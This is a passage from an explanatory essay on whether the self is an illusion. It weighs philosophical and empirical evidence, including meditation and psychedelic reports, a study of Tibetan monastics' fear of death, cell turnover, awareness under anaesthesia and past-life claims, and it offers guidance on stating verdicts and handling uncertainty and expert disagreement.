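The Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi thinks that people who deny the self have overlooked a minimal self. According to *The Chimeric Self* (Compiani, 2019), he holds that an experience is always given to someone, and that this "for-me-ness" stays the same while experiences change. When you taste coffee, the taste is present to you in a way that it isn't to the person across the table. Zahavi doesn't think this for-me-ness is another object alongside the taste, so Hume could not have found it by looking for another perception.

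Compiani, who defends a bundle theory, objects that there is no evidence that experiences belong to a subject. She would say only that they depend on a particular body. It is also unclear how much Zahavi's claim adds. If "for-me-ness" just means that somebody feels the experience, Hume might accept it and still ask what unites one person's experiences. If it means a constant element we can notice in every experience, the claim again depends on introspection, and careful observers disagree about whether they find such an element.

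Galen Strawson agrees with Hume that no inner self lasts a lifetime. But he thinks there can't be an experience without an experiencer, just as there can't be a dent without a surface. He thinks these experiencers are short-lived selves, so Hume's point that no impression is constant doesn't count against them. Strawson says that when he is alone and thinking, his consciousness seems to keep stopping and starting. Other people say theirs flows continuously, so this is weak evidence about how long selves last. His argument that an experience needs an experiencer is stronger, but it doesn't show that the experiencer is a brief inner self. It could be the whole human being, who existed before the experience began.

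Hume, the Buddha and Metzinger give reasons to doubt that a person contains a simple, unchanging thing that does the experiencing. The main weakness of these arguments as a case against your existence is that we would need a further argument to conclude that there is no person.

### "The brain constructs it, so it's an illusion"

The rubber hand illusion and the effects of stimulating the precuneus are good evidence that the brain constructs the sense of self. It doesn't follow that the self is an illusion, because the brain constructs your experience of a table too. Each eye receives a flat image with a gap where the optic nerve leaves, and your brain uses the two images to produce the experience of a solid object with a back you can't see. Metzinger himself says that the whole world as we experience it is a model. If this made things unreal, tables wouldn't exist, and neither would the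 brains that are supposed to construct the sense of self.

We find out whether an experience is an illusion by comparing it with what is there. If you see a table, you can check that it's real by putting a cup on it or asking a friend to lean on it. An amputee's phantom arm is an illusion because the arm is gone, as anyone can see. The fact that her brain constructed the feeling doesn't make it an illusion, since her brain also constructs the feeling of the arm she still has. Similarly, your sense of self places your body in a certain room, and a camera would usually confirm that your body is there. If your sense of self also includes an unchanging core, that part may be wrong.

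If the self is nothing more than the brain's construction, it would still be real in the way that a poem is real even though somebody made it up. It would differ from a table, which exists whether or not anyone perceives it, but people would be under an illusion only if they took the self for something else, such as a soul.

Learning how the brain constructs the experience of being a self can still remove a reason for believing in a soul. If you would feel indivisible whether or not you were, the feeling is no evidence that you are. This part of Metzinger's argument is sound, but it doesn't show that there is no soul.

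### "I lost my self, so there isn't one"

People who say they lost their sense of self describe very different experiences. According to Gibson, people who take up meditation often report feeling less attached to fixed ideas about who they are, a change in the narrative self that may be modest. In one study he reviews, four kinds of meditation all left people more aware of their bodies and better able to let go of distracting thoughts, but none significantly changed how much they thought about themselves. *From Reified Identity to Relational Ipseity* (Aristegui Lagos, García-Campayo and Lamas-Morales, 2026) gives a composite example from group therapy, in which a participant starts with the thought "I am a bad father" and ends up experiencing it as "a thought that comes", not the whole truth about who he is.

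Some experienced meditators go further and report that the separation between the observer and the experience disappears. People who have taken psychedelics say similar things. In 2016 Matthew Nour and colleagues published a questionnaire about such experiences. Some of its statements are about being less absorbed in one's own concerns, which a person could also feel after a pleasant walk. Others are about feeling at one with the universe, and one is about all notion of self and identity dissolving.

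Even if the most dramatic reports of consciousness without a sense of self are accurate, they don't prove that there is no self. That conclusion also requires the premise that if there were a self, every conscious person would experience it. This premise is doubtful, since a patient who can't feel her legs after a spinal anaesthetic still has legs. Likewise, feeling like a self all day doesn't prove that you have an inner self.

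Experienced meditators might reply that their trained attention lets them see what the rest of us miss. They may be better observers, but their traditions also teach them what to expect, and the traditions disagree. *A spectrum of self-processing modes* (Sharma, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares Buddhism with Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy. Both teach that people suffer because they identify with a limited, everyday self. Buddhists conclude that there is no permanent self, while followers of Advaita conclude that the true self is infinite and identical with ultimate reality. If meditators in both traditions have similar experiences, those experiences can't settle which conclusion is right.

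Sharma and colleagues therefore use "non-self" only for a way of experiencing, and take no position on whether a self exists. Aristegui Lagos and colleagues call it a category error to treat "non-self" as a claim about what exists. That is too strong, because many Buddhist philosophers make that claim and argue for it. But avoiding the claim is good advice for anyone whose only evidence is the experience.

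### Monks who deny the self and fear losing it

Researchers can also study how believing that there is no self affects people. Buddhist philosophers have long taught that this belief should reduce the fear of death, and Parfit thought that giving up the idea of a lasting self should change how we feel about dying. *Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) tested this with Tibetan Buddhist monastics living in India and several comparison groups.

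The participants rated how connected they were to their future selves and whether they had a core self that never changes. They also ticked the thoughts that helped them cope with death, one of which was that no self stays the same over time anyway. Another scale measured how much they feared the destruction of the self. Some of them also imagined having a fatal disease and a single dose of medicine that would give them six more months to live. They could keep it or give it to a stranger, and the researchers varied how much longer it would let the stranger live.

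| | Monastic Tibetans | Lay Tibetans | Bhutanese | Hindus in India | Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to future self (0–100) | 6 | 49 | 52 | 57 | 79 |
| Belief in a core self (1–7) | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Cope with death by thinking that no self lasts | 95% | 45% | 75% | 67% | 0% of Christians, 9% of nonreligious |
| Fear of the self's destruction (1–7) | 5.7 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.1 for Christians, 3.3 for nonreligious |
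| Would keep the medicine even if it gave the stranger over five years | 72% | Not asked | Not asked | 34% | 26% of Christians, 31% of nonreligious |

The monastics denied a lasting self more firmly than any other group. All 60 answered zero when asked about their connection to themselves in five years. Yet they feared the destruction of the self far more than any other group. Thirty Buddhist scholars, asked how a good Buddhist should answer the questions about this fear, gave an average answer of only 2.2. The paper's abstract is too broad in describing the monastics as more afraid of death in general, because their total scores for fear of death were similar to those of most other groups.

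Nichols and colleagues suggest that the monastics accept the doctrine but still have an instinctive sense of being the same person, which comes from remembering their past and imagining their future. They cite the autobiography of the Tibetan saint Milarepa, who describes finding his mother's bones and being overcome with grief. Buddhist philosophers themselves distinguish belief in a self from an instinctive attachment to it, which they think only long meditation can remove. None of the participants was a long-term meditator, so the study doesn't test whether long meditation removes this attachment.

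Monastics might also keep the medicine because they expect to do more good with their lives than a random stranger would. *Death and Happiness*, an ethnographic study, reports that people in Tibetan Buddhist culture fear death because they understand it intimately, so the monastics' answers may reflect years of thinking about dying. The word "self" may have confused respondents too. Two-thirds of the Hindus ticked the thought that no self stays the same, although as a group they strongly believed in an unchanging core. They may have had a different self in mind for each question, or ticked whatever sounded comforting.

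The study is good evidence that people can sincerely deny that a lasting self exists and still fear losing it, but it is not evidence about whether they are right to deny it. *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy* similarly distinguishes whether a less self-centred attitude to death is rational from whether it would comfort anyone. Even if the monastics had been perfectly calm, their belief could have been false, just as a belief in heaven can comfort people whether or not heaven exists.

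### Five readings of "the self is an illusion"

Someone who says "The self is an illusion" may mean that people have no souls. This is probably true, given what we know about nerve cells and brain damage, although only philosophical arguments count against a soul that has no physical effects.

The speaker may instead mean that no single centre in the brain is the self. The evidence supports this well, since many connected regions contribute to the sense of self, and the patient R kept most of his sense of self after losing several of the regions where it was proposed to be located. But "illusion" is the wrong word, because few people feel that they are a particular spot in the brain. A self of some other kind could also still exist, just as a country can exist without one building that runs everything.

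A third possibility is that people's pictures of themselves are inaccurate, as nearly everyone's are in some respects. People misjudge their own intelligence, explain choices they never made and feel touch in rubber hands. They also get a lot right, including much about their feelings and how they weigh a choice between two homes. Their pictures of themselves are therefore better described as partly inaccurate than as an illusion, and even an inaccurate picture of someone requires that person to exist.

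The claim that no subject of experience lasts from one year to the next has not been established. Hume, many Buddhists and Strawson accept something like it, and their view is well supported if a lasting subject has to be a simple inner thing that never changes. But if the subject is a human organism, the claim is false, because human organisms usually last for decades. Brain scans and meditation can't show which of these a subject is.

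Finally, the speaker may mean that there is no subject at all. If that means nobody has any experiences, it is false, because wondering whether it is true is itself an experience. A bundle theorist can make the more careful claim that experiences occur in a living body, with no subject beyond the body and the experiences. Nobody has refuted or established that claim, and Hume himself couldn't explain what would unite the experiences in a bundle.

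## How to state a verdict and how confident to be

The five readings of "The self is an illusion" received verdicts ranging from "probably true" to "false". These verdicts are useful only if readers know the standard for each. Five verdicts cover most claims about the self.

| Verdict | When to give it | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The claim is clear, and a careful person who knew the evidence ought to accept it | "Some patients who can't respond at the bedside are aware." |
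| Incorrect | The claim is clear, and a careful person who knew the evidence ought to reject it | "It is incorrect that the medial prefrontal cortex responds only when people think about themselves." |
| Supported but unsettled | The evidence favours the claim, but a serious alternative remains | "The anterior precuneus probably helps produce the feeling of being in one's body, though the evidence comes mainly from people with epilepsy." |
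| Open | The evidence and arguments don't clearly favour one of the main answers | "It is an open question whether a split-brain patient has one stream of consciousness or two." |
| Not assessable until clarified | The claim has several meanings that would get different verdicts, and nothing shows which one the speaker intends | "Whether the self disappears in deep meditation depends on what you mean by 'self'." |

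Calling a claim "incorrect" requires a case against it, not just a lack of evidence for it. You can also give a verdict on the claim's denial. For example, "She probably wasn't aware of anything" means that the evidence supports the denial but doesn't settle the matter.

### What "open" allows

Whether you would survive the teletransporter is an open question, but some answers are worse than others. Police may have too little evidence to charge any of three burglary suspects and still rule out a fourth man who was on camera in another city all night. Similarly, Locke's memory criterion in its original form is a bad basis for an answer about the teletransporter, because Reid showed that it leads to a contradiction. The Cogitate test didn't settle which theory of consciousness is right, but it counted against some of the predictions.

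The reason a question is open also matters, because waiting for a better experiment won't help if there is no fact of the matter.

You may also have to act before anyone knows the answer. Suppose the teletransporter costs the same as a spaceship and gets you to Mars six months sooner, but might kill you. You can reasonably take the spaceship without claiming to know that the teletransporter kills people.

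### How uncertainty accumulates

Suppose a company offers to scan your brain and promises that you will live on as a simulation in its computer. The promise depends on three things, to which we can give invented probabilities:

- The finding that the simulation has your memories and character (0.95).
- A theory of consciousness on which such a simulation would have experiences (0.4).
- The bridge premise that a person survives if her memories and character continue, whatever the cause (0.5).

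If the three are independent, learning that one is right doesn't change the probability of the others. The probability that all three are right is then

0.95 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.19

So the promise is probably false, even though the company is almost certainly right about what its simulation can do. Better engineering would hardly help, because raising the first figure from 0.95 to 0.99 only increases the result from 0.19 to 0.198. Raising the second figure from 0.4 to 0.8 instead would double the result to 0.38.

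The parts often depend on each other. A person may think that a computer could be conscious because she thinks a mind depends on how something is organised, not on what it is made of. If she is right about that, the bridge premise is more likely to be right too. If its probability would be 0.8 were the theory right, the result is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.30. If the theory and the bridge premise contradicted each other, the result would be zero.

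The probability of the whole claim can't be more than 0.4, because a claim can't be more probable than something it requires. It would reach 0.4 only if the other two parts were certain to be right whenever the theory was.

These figures also depend on the assumption that the promise can't come true any other way. If your soul might move into the computer, you could live on even if the bridge premise were false. In that case 0.19 would be the probability that the company's reasons are all correct, and the promise itself would be slightly more probable.

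Nobody can measure the probability of a philosophical premise, so it would be misleading to publish a figure like 0.19 as a finding. It is more useful to set an upper limit on your confidence in the whole claim, which is your confidence in the part you would be least willing to bet on.

### When experts disagree

Experts disagree about both the theory and the bridge premise in this example. Philosophers have asked how much such disagreement should lower a person's confidence, usually by imagining two *peers*, who are equally well placed to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement discusses a case from David Christensen in which two friends, equally reliable in the past, work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should now be about equally confident in the two answers.

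This is the *equal weight view*. On this view, the first friend can discount the second's answer if the second has drunk more wine, but not just because her answer isn't $43, since that is what they disagree about.

*Steadfast views* allow a person to keep her belief unchanged in at least some of these cases. One argument for them is that she may have evidence she can't share, such as an intuition. But the other person may have private evidence too. Another is that if she reasoned correctly, someone else's mistake doesn't change what the evidence supports. Many philosophers find this hard to accept in the restaurant case, where even the friend who got the sum right seems to have a reason to check it.

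On Jennifer Lackey's *justificationist view*, whether you should revise a belief when someone disagrees depends on how good your reasons were beforehand. If a colleague tells you that 2 + 2 isn't 4, you should keep your belief and wonder what is wrong with him. Christensen replies with a lottery example. You have excellent reason to think that your friend's ticket, one of a million, has lost. But if she checks the numbers and says that she has won, you shouldn't assume she misread them.

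On Thomas Kelly's *total evidence view*, the original evidence counts as well as people's opinions about it. Suppose the evidence for a hypothesis justifies only 30% confidence, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. If they split the difference, both will be 80% confident, which Kelly doubts could be reasonable. Supporters of giving both opinions equal weight can reply that each person has learned that another competent person finds the hypothesis likely, which is evidence for it, though misleading.

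Philosophers haven't agreed on any of these views. Their disagreement is awkward for the equal weight view, which seems to imply that its own supporters should doubt it.

Most people who read about the self are not peers of the specialists. If people who have studied personal identity for decades are divided, someone who has read one book about it has little reason to be sure of a bridge premise. Only an extreme steadfast view implies otherwise. But the disagreement should lower her confidence only in what the experts dispute. Philosophers' disputes about survival, for example, are no reason to doubt a brain scan. Not every dissenter should lower her confidence, either. Kelly points out that someone who knows the evidence for the Holocaust needn't become less sure of it after meeting a person who denies it out of ignorance.

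A survey can show how divided experts are, but the percentage who favour a view is not the probability that it is right. In the PhilPapers survey, 44% of philosophers favoured the psychological view. The shares for that question add up to 110%, because people could choose more than one answer, but the probabilities of rival answers can't add up to more than 100%.

The same problem arises with yes-or-no questions. Suppose 60 people out of 100 answer yes, and yes and no were equally likely to begin with. If each person worked out the answer independently and had a 60% chance of getting it right, the probability that the answer is yes is more than 99.9%. But if all 60 copied one teacher, and the other 40 copied another who is just as reliable, there are only two independent opinions and the probability is 50%. Philosophers read many of the same books and teach one another, so their answers are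 not independent. Nobody knows how often they are right, either.

### "Your cells are replaced every seven years, so you are a new person"

The first half of this claim is about biology. In *Retrospective birth dating of cells in humans* (2005), Jonas Frisén's team estimated the age of human cells from the carbon-14 in their DNA. Nuclear weapons tests greatly increased the carbon-14 in the air, and the level has been falling since 1963. The carbon-14 in a cell's DNA matches the level in the air when the cell formed, so measuring it shows roughly how old the cell is.

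Scientific American reported that gut cells from people in their mid-thirties were less than 16 years old, and that muscle from two people in their late thirties was just over 15. But neurons from the cerebellum and the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain, were about as old as the people themselves. In *Adult Neurogenesis in Humans*, Ernst and Frisén (2015) say that most neurons form before birth and that the brain never replaces them, though they also describe new neurons in the adult hippocampus. *Evidence for postnatal neurogenesis in the human amygdala* reports that some neurons in the amygdala also form after birth.

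Figures for the whole body can easily mislead, because the body can make as many new cells as it contains without replacing every cell. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Cell Replacement by the Numbers*, the body makes about 330 billion new cells a day, enough to equal its total number of cells in roughly 80 days. But ScienceAlert reports that blood and gut cells account for more than 98% of this turnover.

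So the first half is incorrect. A more careful speaker might say that the body replaces much of its *material*, since the University of Virginia School of Medicine's *The Distribution of Cellular Turnover in the Human Body* (2021) notes that the components of long-lived cells still change.

The conclusion "you are a new person" also requires the premise that nobody can survive the gradual replacement of her material. None of the main views of personal identity supports that premise. Organisms stay alive by exchanging material with their surroundings, memories and character can continue during the exchange, and a soul wouldn't be made of cells. If the premise were true and the exchange took seven years, no person could last ten years.

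A fair verdict would be, "Your body doesn't replace all its cells every seven years, because most neurons last a lifetime. Even if it did, you would still be the same person on any of the main views." If the speaker meant only that you have changed a lot in seven years, that may well be correct, but the age of your cells is poor evidence for it.

### "I was unconscious throughout the operation"

A woman who says she was unconscious throughout an operation usually means that she remembers nothing between the anaesthetic room and waking up. But she would also remember nothing if she had been aware and then forgotten, and most anaesthetic drugs impair memory even at doses too low to make someone unconscious. Better evidence has to come from observations made during the operation.

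This is difficult because surgical patients often receive a drug that paralyses their muscles, so they couldn't signal even if they were awake. In the *isolated forearm technique*, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm before injecting that drug. The cuff keeps the drug from reaching the patient's hand, so researchers can ask the patient to squeeze a researcher's hand.

Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues tried this with 260 adults shortly after the anaesthetist inserted a breathing tube (*Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, 2017). Twelve patients (4.6%) responded, and five of them squeezed a second time to say they were in pain. The researchers later questioned 253 of the patients, and none remembered anything from the operation.

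The University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022) describes a second study, of 338 patients aged 18 to 40. In it, 11% responded to commands, and about half of those signalled pain. Nobody remembered the commands, although one patient clearly recalled the surgery.

In *Isolated forearm technique*, Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018) combined 22 studies and found a much higher figure, with 393 of 1,131 patients (35%) responding at some point. But most of the studies were of low quality, their results varied widely, and Linassi's team judged 16 of the 34 drug combinations inadequate, so the figure is a poor guide to a typical operation.

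A response doesn't prove that the patient was experiencing surgery. In the study of younger patients, 13 people moved after a command but not after a nonsense sentence, and four did the opposite, so some of the movements were probably not answers. Odor (2026), in *Accidental awareness during general anaesthesia*, also describes *dysanaesthesia*, in which a patient can respond to speech but doesn't consciously perceive the surgery. This is harder to believe of patients who squeezed again to report pain. A patient who doesn't respond might still be aware but unable to follow the request.

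She might also have been dreaming. *Dreaming during anaesthesia* (Sikka, Hu and Heifets, 2026) reviewed 157 studies. In large clinical trials, typically 3% to 8% of patients remembered a dream. In experiments with healthy volunteers, whom researchers usually questioned as soon as they woke, often 40% to 80% did. The drugs and methods differed, but many surgical patients may dream and forget it before anyone asks.

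The woman's statement therefore needs three verdicts:

- "I remember nothing" is correct, if she is sincere. A direct question might still prompt a memory. Odor reports that about one or two patients in 1,000 recall something when asked, compared with one in 19,600 who mention it unprompted.
- "I was never aware of the operation" is supported but unsettled. In the two larger studies, roughly nine in ten patients or more didn't respond, but the researchers tested them only around the time the tube went in. The anaesthetist's notes could make the claim more or less likely, because continuous anaesthesia before the tube went in reduced the risk.
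- "I had no experiences at all" is open, because she may have had a dream that she no longer remembers.

If she asks for one sentence, it could be "You were probably never aware of the operation, but remembering nothing doesn't prove it."

### "I lived before as someone else"

Suppose a five-year-old boy says that he used to be a fisherman who drowned near a certain village. Parts of this are easy to check, such as whether a fisherman drowned there and whether he had the wife, boat and dog the boy describes. For a fair test, an investigator should write down everything the boy says before looking for a match, and count the mistakes as well as the successes. Otherwise it would be easy to find some drowned fisherman who roughly fits. The investigator should also find out whether the boy could have heard the story from his family or seen it on television.

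Claiming to remember a past life isn't in itself a sign that something is wrong with a child. Pehlivanova, Cozzolino and Tucker (2024), in *Impact of children's purported past-life memories*, followed up 23 American adults who had reported past lives when they were young, and found that they seemed to be leading normal, productive lives. The study examined how the experience had affected them, so their success is not evidence that the memories were accurate.

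The apparent memories of past lives that adults sometimes have under hypnosis deserve less trust. *A court ruled case on therapy‐induced false memories* describes the 1990s dispute over patients who recovered memories of abuse in therapy. Many memory researchers argued that hypnosis and similar techniques could suggest events that had never happened. A client who hopes to discover a past life, and whose therapist expects her to, is in a similar position. She may sincerely report vivid scenes, but we can't tell from their vividness where they came from.

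Even accurate memories with no ordinary explanation wouldn't prove that the boy was the fisherman. In Parfit's example, Jane has an apparent memory of Venice that came from Paul's brain, but this doesn't make her Paul. The boy would have information about the fisherman's life, and we would need a bridge premise to conclude that he had lived it. The psychological view won't easily provide one, since a few memories are far less than the overlapping chains it requires. *Is past life regression therapy ethical?* makes the related objection that no chain of memories connects most people with any earlier life.

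Believers usually say that a soul connects the two lives. If souls carry memories, there could be evidence as strong as the buried bracelet in Parfit's example, but nobody has produced any. If souls carry nothing that anyone could detect, we would observe the same things whether the boy had been the fisherman or someone else. We can't rule out such a soul by experiment, but it gives us no reason to choose the fisherman.

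"I have vivid memories that seem to come from another life" may be a correct report. Checking whether the details match a real person takes records and witnesses, and the answer may vary from case to case. A fair verdict on the claim of a past life would be "You probably didn't live before as someone else, though no test could exclude a soul that leaves no trace."

### Four common errors

One error is to present a philosophical thesis as a finding, as in "Neuroscience has proved that you are your brain." Neuroscientists have shown that people need their brains to think, but animalists accept that and still hold that you are the whole organism. The usual sign of this error is that the researchers would have observed the same thing if the thesis were false.

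It is a mistake to treat a missing theory as missing facts. Mapping an octopus's nervous system would help us find out whether it feels pain, but we would also need a theory about which kinds of activity come with feelings. People who make this mistake tend to promise that better data will settle a question without saying which result would favour which answer.

An experience doesn't prove a claim about what the self is. "I felt myself merge with the universe, so I'm not a separate being" contains a report and a conclusion, and the speaker's authority supports only the report. If you ask her for more evidence, she may tell you how intense or certain the feeling was, but people can feel certain and be wrong, as a drunk driver may be when he feels sure he is in control of the car.

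It is a mistake to correct a report of feeling as if it were a theory. When a widower says that part of him died with his wife, a friend might point out that all his organs are working. The friend is right about the organs, but the widower was describing a feeling. The mistake does more harm when a woman with depersonalisation tells her doctor that she feels unreal and the doctor answers that she is obviously real, which she already knows. The doctor could more usefully ask when the feeling started and what makes it worse.
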